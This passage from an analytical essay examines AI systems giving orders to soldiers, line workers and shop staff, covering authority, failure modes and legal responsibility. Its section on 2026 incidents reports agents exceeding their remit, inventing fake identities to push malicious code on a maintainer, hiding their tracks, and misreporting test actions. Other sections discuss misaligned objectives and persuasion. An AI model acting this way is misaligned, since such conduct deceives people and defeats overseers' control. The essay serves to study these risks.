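Whether AI command would carry the insulting meaning probably depends on what the system orders and why. Passengers do not think less of a pilot because TCAS told her to climb. If an army sent soldiers across a minefield to spare an expensive robot, it would clearly be treating their lives as worth less than the robot, even if a human officer gave the order. Between these cases, the meaning is uncertain and can change. Parents whose daughter died because an officer overruled a reliable system might feel that the army had valued the officer's pride above her life.

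An objection that depends on how people see things can still matter, since an army whose soldiers feel degraded will have trouble keeping them. But it gives no strong reason to forbid machine orders in every setting. It counts most against orders likely to kill the people who receive them, and Sparrow and Henschke also found it forceful there. They think a final verdict would require resolving the conflict between Kantian intuitions and a concern for consequences, and that anyone who opposes putting people under machine command needs to make those intuitions clearer and stronger.

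### Whether soldiers and employees consent

Much of Sparrow and Henschke's reply depends on soldiers having consented when they enlisted. Conscripts did not consent, and several armies at war today rely on them. Volunteers consented to particular terms. American recruits, for example, swear to obey the orders of the President and of "the officers appointed over me", and someone who took that oath ten years ago had no reason to think an officer might be a piece of software.

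The army could answer that the soldier is still obeying the officer who authorised the system. That holds if an officer can delegate command to a machine, but then the soldier's consent adds little. It would be more honest to tell new recruits that a machine may direct them in combat, and to explain what it may order and how often it makes mistakes. The army could offer serving soldiers a choice of posts, although this might worsen a shortage of infantry.

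Soldiers also cannot withdraw their consent as most people can. A patient may stop a treatment halfway through, but a soldier who walks away from a battle commits a crime, and armies could hardly function otherwise. But consent that is so hard to withdraw should cover only what the person could reasonably foresee when giving it, and it is difficult to foresee how a system will behave when it changes with every update.

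Although the line worker can resign, his employment contract is weak evidence that he accepts any particular instruction, because he has a mortgage and perhaps only one utility within driving distance. If every utility in the country used the same control system, he could avoid its orders only by leaving the trade. He has agreed to a job with certain duties and safety rules, and a reasonable employer would not take that as agreement to close a switch when the worker thinks doing so will kill someone.

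Even perfect consent would answer only some of the objections. On Kant's view, treating people as mere tools is wrong even if they agree to it. On the republican view, someone who agrees to be enslaved is still dominated. Consent is most useful against the objection that soldiers never agreed to take orders from machines, but it doesn't fix a system that issues orders carelessly.

### What binds the platoon and the line worker

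In the platoon case, Raz's test depends on how good the system's sudden orders are in towns like this one. The soldiers believe the open ground is dangerous, but the system has presumably taken that into account, and if they count it again they are substituting their own judgement for the system's. It would be different if they could see something the system probably could not, such as a hand-painted sign warning of mines across the street, because an order replaces only the reasons its source was in a position to weigh.

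On Darwall's view, the soldiers should ask whether someone with authority over them put the system in charge and whether this order is within its limits. If so, a soldier who stays in the building disobeys his captain. If not, the order is like a fire alarm, which sensible people heed though it has no authority over them. He has nearly the same reason to run either way, but if he stays and survives, his officers may hold him to account for disobedience only if the order bound him. Since nobody can work this out in 60 seconds, the army would have to tell its soldiers before the operation which of the system's orders are binding.

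The line worker is in the same position as Raz's pharmacologist, at least on where his colleague is. The system can't borrow authority from the human system operator either. The federal rule on re-energising lines also binds her, so she has no authority to order the switch closed while a man is working there, and can't lend the software any.

The worker may be mistaken, but his refusal would still be worth protecting. Suppose the records are right in 99 of every 100 cases where a worker raises such a doubt. A company that honoured every refusal would accept 99 unnecessary delays to prevent one electrocution.

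## When the AI in command is wrong, compromised or misaligned

The line worker who won't close the switch could be right for several reasons, and the message ordering it closed would be the same in each case. Someone may have released the wrong clearance by mistake, or an attacker may have got into the control system and changed its records. Or the records may be accurate, and the system ordered the switch closed anyway because its developers built it to restore power quickly and its objective treats the man on the line only as a delay.

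An AI in command can fail in three different ways. It can make an error because it is working from false or unfamiliar data. An outsider can compromise it by forging or altering its orders. It can also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal other than the one its developers or users intended. No single remedy will cover all three, since better records don't keep out an attacker and better security doesn't correct a bad goal.

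### How a fault becomes an order

People can often trace false data to a source, such as a mistyped line number. Unfamiliar data are harder to deal with, because nothing in them is incorrect. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston. It would perform badly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different, and it could give wrong answers without indicating any uncertainty.

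Suppose the platoon's system was trained to recognise artillery in open country and is now processing images of a town. It classifies a crane truck as a gun, calculates that the platoon's building is within range and orders the platoon to leave. A supervising officer sees a gun symbol on her map, and the platoon leader receives only the order. A human observer might have reported that the object could be a gun but was hard to make out, and that doubt would have been useful to both.

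An outsider can get a false order to the platoon by imitating the system, by breaking in and editing a real order, or by feeding the system false data so that it composes the order itself. Digital signatures work well against imitation. The system attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the soldiers' radios reject any message without a valid one. But a signature doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the key or if the data were false. An enemy who wanted the platoon in the open might only need a decoy that looks like a gun about to fire. The system would then issue the wrong order itself, with a valid signature.

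People can also manipulate AI systems that accept ordinary language. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recalls how Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI agent running a vending machine into giving away its whole stock. A command system that accepts reports from the field has to accept messages from people under stress, some of whom may have lost their usual equipment, and an enemy could impersonate one of them.

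An AI system can be misaligned even when its data is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. Suppose a grid company scores its control system on customer-minutes without power, which is the number of customers cut off multiplied by the minutes they wait. A dead line serves 3,000 homes, and the crew working on it needs another 20 minutes to get clear. Waiting for them adds 60,000 customer-minutes to the total. The score doesn't include the crew's safety, because the designers assumed the clearance procedure would protect them, so the system scores better by ordering the switch closed before the crew is clear. More accurate data would only help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Tests might not reveal the problem if the crews in them always cleared the line promptly, so that hurrying them never improved the score.

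### What the system gains from having people under it

A control system can operate only the equipment that engineers have connected to it. Many switches have no motor, so someone has to turn a handle. If the system can order a line worker to turn it, the system's faults can affect those switches too. Commercial AI agents already get people to do physical work for them, though by paying rather than giving orders. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines whose AI agents choose the stock and set the prices. The agents can't restock the machines themselves, but they can ask Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in small businesses, to do it for a fee.

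Staff also have credentials that the AI system lacks. Engineers often keep critical equipment off the network, or require a badge, key or password for dangerous functions, so that someone who takes over one computer cannot reach everything else. A technician who follows the system's orders can defeat this protection without knowing it. An attacker who controls the system can use it to order her to enter her code and restart a pump, without needing to know the code.

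Giving one AI authority over many people also means that its mistakes can affect all of them at once. Suppose 40 officers each command a platoon, and each gives a wrong order 5% of the time, independently of the others. On average two of the 40 orders are wrong, and more than six are wrong less than 1% of the time. Now suppose one AI commands all 40 platoons and has a fault that makes all its orders wrong 5% of the time. The average is still two, but 5% of the time all 40 platoons receive a wrong order together. An army can usually recover from sending two platoons down the wrong street, but it could lose the battle if it sends all 40.

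### Agents that exceeded their remit in 2026

The bounded arrangement works only if the AI stays within its bounds, and in 2026 some of the most advanced models did not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates such models, found this by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents used that access to take 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. No agent tried to break out of the test environment, but these actions went beyond the task.

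In the most serious case, in late July, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Only the project's maintainers could approve the change, so the agent researched them, created several fake identities and used these to press one maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation has found no real-world harm.

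No one had told the agent to deceive anybody. AISI thinks it was persistently pursuing its task and found deception as one way to do so. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules, but in others they exceeded the task's scope even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that such models needed this instruction. It is also unclear how far the agents recognized that the people were real.

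The maintainer had no duty to obey the agent, so the agent had to invent people to apply pressure. In a command system where the maintainer was its subordinate, the agent could have ordered the maintainer to approve the code.

AISI also found that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. If an army plans to have a second AI check the first one's orders, this finding is a reason not to assume that the two would fail independently.

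Two months later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not always disclose accurately what it had done in tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

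The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to balance staying within scope with pushing through obstacles. A military system would face the same trade-off. It would lose much of the speed that made it attractive if it referred every obstacle to a captain, but if it always looked for a way round, it might eventually find one outside the valley where the captain had authorised it to operate.

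Newer models don't necessarily get worse at staying within their authorised scope. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company was assessing its own product, but it also reported the unfavourable finding about Astra's successor, at some commercial cost. An army could not assume that an update would keep to the limits its predecessor had respected.

These tests are indirect evidence about command systems. The agents were working on computer tasks, not directing soldiers or line crews, and AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions have. Mythos 5 exceeded its remit in nine of 43 runs, but an AI commander would not necessarily do so at the same rate. The incidents do show that an advanced system can act outside its task without anyone intending it. A developer who claims that a command system will respect its limits therefore needs evidence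 from tests of that system, and the army should also be able to block orders without the AI's cooperation.

### An AI that argues back

The line worker may object to an order, and a current AI system can answer him. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive such answers can be, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had only a neutral chat. The best human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

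| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also persuaded people to donate more money. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7p.

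The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims.

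When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A short-lived effect could still be enough in the switch case, because the worker only has to stay persuaded until they close the switch.

But these people were discussing politics with strangers and had little at stake. A man who thinks his colleague is about to die should be much harder to persuade than someone with a mild opinion about a policy. The platoon has no time for discussion. Persuasion seems more dangerous further up the chain of command, where an officer may spend weeks reading a system's explanations of its own mistakes before deciding whether to keep using it. A company could let the system state its evidence to the line worker once, in a short message, and then pass his objection to a person.

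### An AI manager in a shop and a café

Andon Labs has also let AI agents manage staff. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes Luna, an agent that received $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company started a similar trial in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona runs a café.

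Luna was a weak boss. One worker told Pirate Wires that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". An employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written, and someone at Andon Labs had to tell it to look the policy up. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna then recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

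Andon Labs made much of the decision in this firing, as it had every right to, although the press reported the case as the first time an AI had fired a person. It is worrying that a few messages changed the outcome, because an imposter who reached Luna through the same channel might also have led to someone losing their job. The Next Web notes that Anthropic, which ran an earlier shop trial with Andon Labs, still records "concerning levels of naivety" about imposters.

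Accounts of Mona are mixed, even from the same barista. In Farrant (2026), *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*, Kajetan Grzelczak calls it "surprisingly a good boss" and says he is free to voice his opinions. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, he complains that it messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases himself.

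Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, and Mona suggested the high-speed oven until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

### When people can stop a bad order

The cases of the baristas and the software maintainer support an argument for AI command. An autonomous weapon can act on a mistake directly, but when a system works through people, they have a chance to stop the mistake. AISI says human judgement helped prevent the worst outcomes in July. It cites a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. It also warns that in several cases people's vigilance only narrowly prevented worse outcomes, and that there was no technical barrier that would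 reliably stop a more capable agent.

The maintainer was in an unusually good position to refuse. The maintainer could read the code rather than rely on what the fake identities claimed about it. Maintainers can generally take as long as they need to check a proposed change before approving it, and strangers on the internet can't punish them for saying no. People who receive orders from an AI are a dependable safeguard only if they similarly have independent information, time to check the orders, and freedom from punishment for refusing.

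Information is independent if the system did not supply it. The baristas knew about eggs and ovens before they met Mona. If the line worker asks the control system whether his colleague has left and it says yes, he has learned nothing new, because the answer may come from the same faulty record. He has to see his colleague or reach him by radio. To guard against a forged order, he can call the control room on a separate line, provided that the person who answers doesn't simply read from the same screen.

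How much time he needs depends on what he has to check. ARI proposes that US law guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds is enough to cancel an obviously mistaken attack, but the platoon could not find out in 60 seconds whether the artillery exists.

Penalties can deter people from challenging an AI's order even when they are sure it is wrong. Mona's staff displayed the AI's stranger purchases on a shelf that customers could see, which few people would risk with a human boss's mistakes. They could take that risk because Andon Labs employed them and had promised to protect them. An Amazon worker whose score falls with every pause has much less freedom to object, as does a soldier who may face a court martial.

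People also need the power to do something sensible instead. In June, two doctors tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline. According to The Next Web, the employee could not take payment in any form because nobody had authorised him to. If a grid company's crews could act only on the system's instructions, they would also be unable to act when it failed, and more would be at stake.

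Sending orders to many people can help, because any of them might notice a fault. Suppose a corrupted database leads a grid control system to send bad switching orders to 40 crews. Each crew has a 10% chance of noticing, independently of the others, and a 2% chance of wrongly objecting to a good order. The company accepts each crew's refusal immediately, but must also decide how many objections should halt the orders to everyone else.

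| Objections needed to halt all orders | Chance of halting a bad batch | Chance of halting a good batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 55% |
| 2 | 92% | 19% |
| 3 | 78% | 5% |

With a threshold of two or three objections, even fairly inattentive crews would stop most bad batches. But the calculation assumes that the objections arrive before the other crews have acted, and that the crews don't all rely on the same display. If they do, they will probably all miss the fault.

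Even attentive people can miss misalignment, because each order may look reasonable by itself. A system scored on keeping repairs short might give every crew slightly too little rest. Each crew would see only its own tight schedule and find no reason to refuse it. To find the cause, someone would have to compare hundreds of schedules with the accident reports, using records that the system could not edit.

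## Who answers for an AI's order

When an AI's order kills someone, investigators will probably start with the person who carried it out, because his actions are the easiest to see. Whether he did wrong depends on whether he was required to obey, allowed to refuse or required to refuse. Military law has detailed rules on this for orders from people, but courts would have to stretch them to cover orders from machines.

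### When soldiers must obey and when they must refuse

In 1906 the jurist Lassa Oppenheim wrote that commanders alone answered for the violations they ordered, so nobody could punish the soldiers who committed them. Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* contrasts this with the view, which began with the Nuremberg Tribunal, that superior orders are never a defence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), is a compromise. Under its Article 33, someone who commits a crime on the orders of a government or a superior is still guilty unless three conditions all hold:

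- He had a legal obligation to obey.
- He did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes.

The United States has not joined the ICC, but its own rule is similar. Under the texts reprinted in the Orders Project's guide for lawyers, *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), acting on orders is a defence unless the accused knew they were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people. Otherwise they may presume that an order is lawful and don't have to examine it for doubtful points. American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order, as an article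 on Lawfare, a US national security law site, explains.

Other countries give soldiers more freedom to refuse orders. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* contrasts the American rule with Germany's, under which an order must respect human dignity and be of use for service. If one AI directed a joint operation, a German soldier might be free to refuse an order that an American had to obey.

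Danger alone doesn't make an order unlawful. Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* distinguishes unlawful orders from merely negligent ones, which may carry a high degree of risk. Under the US rules, a soldier's conscience or personal philosophy does not excuse disobedience. If the order to cross the open ground is otherwise valid, the platoon cannot lawfully refuse it just because they think it will get them killed.

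The duty to refuse works best when the crime is visible, as when a sailor can see that the people in the water are helpless. But whether an order to fire on the vehicle at the crossroads is lawful depends on who is in the vehicle, and the soldier may know only what the system has told him. The US Defense Department's manual limits the duty to refuse when a subordinate isn't competent to judge whether an order breaks the rules. Walker-Munro wants military personnel to be able to check a system's information, for instance against aerial surveillance, before anyone issues an order based on it. By the time a soldier receives an order directly from the system, the chance to do that has passed.

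### Whether an AI's instruction is legally an order

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal law, defines several disobedience offences. The maximum sentences below come from the 2024 Manual for Courts-Martial.

| Offence | Source of the order or duty | Maximum confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 90: wilfully disobeying a superior officer | The soldier's superior commissioned officer | 5 years, though a court may impose death in wartime |
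| Article 91: wilfully disobeying a warrant officer, sergeant or similar | A person who holds that rank | 2 years for a warrant officer's order, 1 year for the others |
| Article 92(1): breaking a general order or regulation | The President, a department secretary or a senior commander | 2 years |
| Article 92(2): disobeying another lawful order | A member of the armed forces whom the soldier had a duty to obey | 6 months |
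| Article 92(3): dereliction of duty | Any source of military duty, including a standard procedure or custom | 3 months if negligent, 6 months if wilful, and longer if someone dies |

An AI has no commission or rank and is not a member of the armed forces, so a soldier who ignores an instruction that comes only from the AI does not seem to violate Article 90, 91 or 92(2). Article 91 does not protect a person who is temporarily acting as a sergeant, so it probably would not protect a machine that does a sergeant's job.

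An army could still punish the soldier by tracing the instruction back to a person, which is easy in the approval arrangement. The Orders Project reprints the manual's rule that an order's form and method of transmission don't matter as long as the order is understandable. If the captain approves a movement order that the AI drafted, it is her order, just as it would be if a clerk had typed it.

Disobedience is harder to prosecute under the bounded arrangement. Article 90 requires "a specific mandate to do or not to do a specific act", but the captain's order to follow the system until dawn leaves every specific act to the system. A prosecutor might have to rely on Article 92 instead. The army could publish a regulation requiring obedience to the system, which would bind soldiers even if they had never read it. Even a civilian could issue the regulation, since an article on Lawfare includes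 the secretary of the Army among those whose general orders fall under Article 92(1). But regulations that only offer guidelines or advice may not be enforceable, so the army would have to state plainly that the system's instructions were mandatory. It could also make obedience part of a standard procedure and charge a soldier who disobeyed with dereliction.

The penalty for refusing the same instruction could therefore range from five years' confinement to none, depending on the army's paperwork. Under Articles 90 and 91, prosecutors would also have to prove that the soldier knew the rank of the person giving the order, which would be difficult if his radio displayed the captain's orders and the AI's in the same way.

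The same uncertainty could hurt soldiers who obey. Article 33 covers orders from a government or a superior, and an AI may be neither. A soldier might then face punishment under army regulations for disobeying the system, yet have no defence of superior orders if he obeyed it and committed a war crime.

The ICC's first ruling on the defence gives some support to a soldier who obeyed an AI. Al Hassan belonged to an armed group that ran Timbuktu, in Mali, without being a recognised government. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, the German foreign ministry lawyer Fin-Jasper Langmack reads the judgment as implicitly accepting that such a group can create a legal obligation to obey. People in its hierarchy faced punishment for disobedience whatever outsiders thought of its laws. By the same reasoning, a soldier whose army punishes him for disobeying an AI should be able to use the defence.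 The analogy is imperfect, because the superiors in Timbuktu were people. The judges gave the issue only three pages of an 822-page judgment, and found that Al Hassan had not substantiated his claim.

A soldier misled by the system about the facts will often not need this defence. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked them. A gunner who fires on a bus because the system identified it as an armoured vehicle does not intend to attack civilians.

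Under the ruling, the defence covers people who commit a crime but not those who only assist or contribute to it. Langmack objects that someone arranging supplies from a remote command centre may find it harder than the direct perpetrator to recognise a crime. AI command could put many more people in this position by splitting an operation into small tasks. One soldier closes a road, another delivers fuel and a third unlocks a gate, and none of them knows that the fuel is for burning a village. They should escape conviction because assisting a crime requires a guilty purpose or knowledge, but they would have to rely on that argument alone.

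A country could remove much of this uncertainty by treating every order from an authorised AI as the order of a named officer, much as Australia's Migration Act treats a computer's decisions as the minister's own. The rule would have to apply both when the army punishes a soldier for refusing an order and when a soldier argues in his defence that he was obeying one. It could not bind the ICC, but it would give the court's judges a human superior to identify.

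### Command responsibility under Article 28

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for crimes that she should have prevented or punished, even if she did not order them. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to prove three main elements against a military commander, in addition to a crime by her forces:

- The forces were under her effective control, and the crime resulted from her failure to exercise that control properly.
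- She knew that they were committing or about to commit crimes, or should have known in the circumstances.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

Suppose that during the night the captain's system orders a squad to burn the houses in a village, and the squad does so. The captain probably still had effective control, since the soldiers belonged to her company and she could have cancelled the system's authority by radio. Her lawyer could argue that she could not keep track of hundreds of orders an hour. If the enemy had jammed her radio before the order went out, she may have had no control at that point. A prosecutor would then have to argue that she had failed earlier, by starting the operation without a way to stop the system.

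Proving that the captain knew is harder. Suppose one order in 10,000 can be carried out only by committing a crime, and the system issues 1,000 orders a night. Over 30 nights she can expect three such orders, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. She knows that a criminal order is very likely, but not when it will come or who will receive it. It is unclear whether this counts as knowing that her soldiers were "about to commit" a crime. The case against her would be much stronger if the system had ordered soldiers to burn another village the night before, or if testers had warned her that it mistook houses for ammunition stores.

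Civilian superiors face a more lenient standard. They are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A civilian official who supervised the system's users would therefore be harder to convict than the captain for the same inattention.

As for the third element, the captain could have shut the system down, told the squad to stop or sent a patrol to investigate. She can't punish the AI, but she can report the soldiers and anyone who misconfigured the system. If only the supplier can examine the software, the phrase "within her power" may protect her, though less so if she chose to deploy a system that nobody in the army could inspect.

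Article 28 also requires that her forces commit a crime, which usually means that a soldier acted with the necessary intent. If the system's message wrongly describes the houses as abandoned enemy stores, the soldiers may honestly believe it and commit no crime. The captain may then have no command responsibility, so a more convincing false message could make it harder to convict her.

The law might also treat the order as the captain's own. The Rome Statute holds a person responsible for ordering a crime or committing it through another person, whether or not that other person is guilty. If the captain gave the system the goal of driving civilians out of the valley by burning their homes, she could be guilty even though the AI chose the houses and wrote every order. Grimal and Pollard propose that AI systems should be able to reject unlawful human orders, which would be a useful check here.

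If she had no such aim, treating the order as hers would not establish the intent needed to convict her of a war crime. An American court could hold an insurer to a notice that its computer had sent by mistake because that dispute was about who should pay.

A commander may lose her command even if she is not convicted of a crime. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another. The navy removes her because she remains responsible for the ship. Commanders' duties under humanitarian law also extend beyond the crimes that the International Criminal Court can try, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*. The Rome Statute preserves the responsibility of states, so victims may have a claim against a country even if no court can convict anyone.

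### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. If a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to do either. Blaming them would then be unfair, and there may be nobody else to blame.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmer may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes choose badly, and the officer cannot control its choices. Punishing a machine makes little sense. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

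The responsibility gap is narrower in one respect when an AI works through people. If it orders soldiers to shoot prisoners and they do, the soldiers are guilty because the order was manifestly unlawful. Also, not every death without a culprit reveals a gap. If a human lieutenant makes a reasonable mistake, her soldiers may die without anyone being to blame.

The difficult cases are orders that seem ordinary to the people who receive them but would be blameworthy if a person had given them. A lieutenant who knowingly sacrificed three soldiers to save a replaceable vehicle could face a court martial. An AI might make the same choice because of a weight in its objective that nobody had examined. If the order was to hold a bridge, the soldiers would see nothing unusual in it, and the captain might notice only that the defence succeeded.

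One reply is to assign responsibility beforehand. Devitt proposes doing this through advance directives, with explicit terms that investigators could examine after an incident. Filler argues that any gap in responsibility comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and that commanders can delegate carrying out a task but not responsibility for it. When a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, Filler traces responsibility to the earlier decisions about the system's limits.

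Having an officer sign for an AI system works well for some kinds of responsibility. An army can decide in advance who must test the system, who must stop it and whose career will suffer if it fails. A captain who knows she will answer for the system has a strong reason to ask for its error rates before she signs. But signing doesn't enable her to foresee its mistakes, and Devitt accepts that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. If a court convicted her just because her name was on the form, it would be making her a scapegoat.

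Detailed records help, though Filler warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A log may show that the system ordered the platoon out because it had misidentified a crane truck as a gun, but someone still has to explain why the army used a system that made such mistakes in towns.

Another reply is to share responsibility. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls for rules that divide it between operators and system designers and set out each side's duties to prevent, detect and remedy harm. Such rules could stop a supplier and an army from each assuming that the other had tested the system in towns. They may not help if a failure came from several decisions that were each defensible but reckless in combination. For example, testers might accept a small error rate, a general might extend the system's area of operation by a few kilometres, and the supplier might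 release an update that made its orders slightly riskier.

For such cases, Devitt's separate chapter on civilian harm draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who thinks military organisations should themselves count as moral agents. Critics reply that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. But it can pay compensation and change its procedures, and those may matter more to victims than what anyone feels.

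### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame may fall on the wrong person more often than on nobody. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system he or she barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

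One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but the operators believed the valve had closed. The light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the panel had misled them. A line worker could face the same problem if "clear" on his screen meant only that someone had entered a release in the database.

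It can be hard to decide whether the nearest person deserves the blame for an accident. In Arizona in 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety practices, and the car's software had failed to identify Herzberg correctly as a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had failed at her job, but Uber had designed it to require hours of watching a mostly reliable machine.

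Devitt predicts that society will punish operators after military incidents, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability. Devitt argues that people are blameworthy only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and had real control over their decision. An officer who has to approve 120 orders an hour has 30 seconds for each, so for most orders she may meet none of these conditions. If her superiors set that pace and then punish her for missing one bad order, they are using her to absorb the blame for a failure she may have had little power to prevent.

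In an article on The Cove, a former participant in such decisions describes a similar position. An Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an allied country's AI has recommended. The commander did not build or review the system and cannot fully audit it, but must answer for the result under Australian law. According to the article, Australia has published no operational standard for making this decision. An inquiry would therefore have to judge the commander by a standard that nobody had set out beforehand.

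Senior leaders may escape blame when an AI gives the orders. Filler uses the term "moral car washing" for cases in which leaders say they lacked knowledge or control, so accountability falls on their subordinates. AI command could make that claim more believable, because a general may truthfully say that she never saw the order. Investigators would need to ask who chose the system and set its limits and pace, as well as who took the final action.

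### Operators, employers and suppliers

A line worker who disobeys an instruction risks being fired, not court-martialled. But if he obeys and kills someone, he generally cannot use superior orders as a defence. His employer's instruction may help to show that he acted reasonably, but much less so if he believed a colleague was still working on the line.

The employer has the main legal duty to keep workers safe, and still has it when software gives the orders. In the United States, federal safety regulators can fine employers but not individual workers. An employer whose wilful violation of a safety standard kills a worker can also face up to six months in prison. In Britain, a company can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its activities played a substantial part in a gross breach of its duty of care. A prosecutor could therefore focus on the managers'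 decision to install the system without independent checks.

The certified system operator is in a more awkward position. North American grid companies must staff their control rooms with these operators. If software writes a switching order and the operator lets it through as an Operating Instruction, the order is formally hers. Fines for breaking the reliability rules go to the company, but she could lose her certification or her job. The more orders she has to pass without checking, the more likely she is to be blamed for errors she had little chance to catch.

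Families may have a stronger claim against the supplier than against the employer. Most American states pay compensation for deaths at work whether or not anyone was at fault, and in return usually prevent the family from suing the employer for negligence. The family can still sue a supplier whose defective product caused the death. The family might argue that the system should have required confirmation from the crew, or that the supplier should have warned the utility about false clearances. American courts have disagreed over whether software counts as a product in such cases. The European Union's new product liability directive includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

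The supplier would probably answer that the utility had entered false data or skipped a required check. A contract might also make the utility responsible for confirming every clearance. That term would be reasonable if the system gave crews time to confirm them, but a court should be sceptical if the supplier had sold the system by promising to eliminate such checks.

Workers have some legal protection when they refuse a dangerous order. In 1974, two men at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above the floor. A colleague had recently fallen through it and died. Their supervisor sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them from retaliation. The regulation applies if a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative and has too little time to call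 in the regulators. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to correct the danger.

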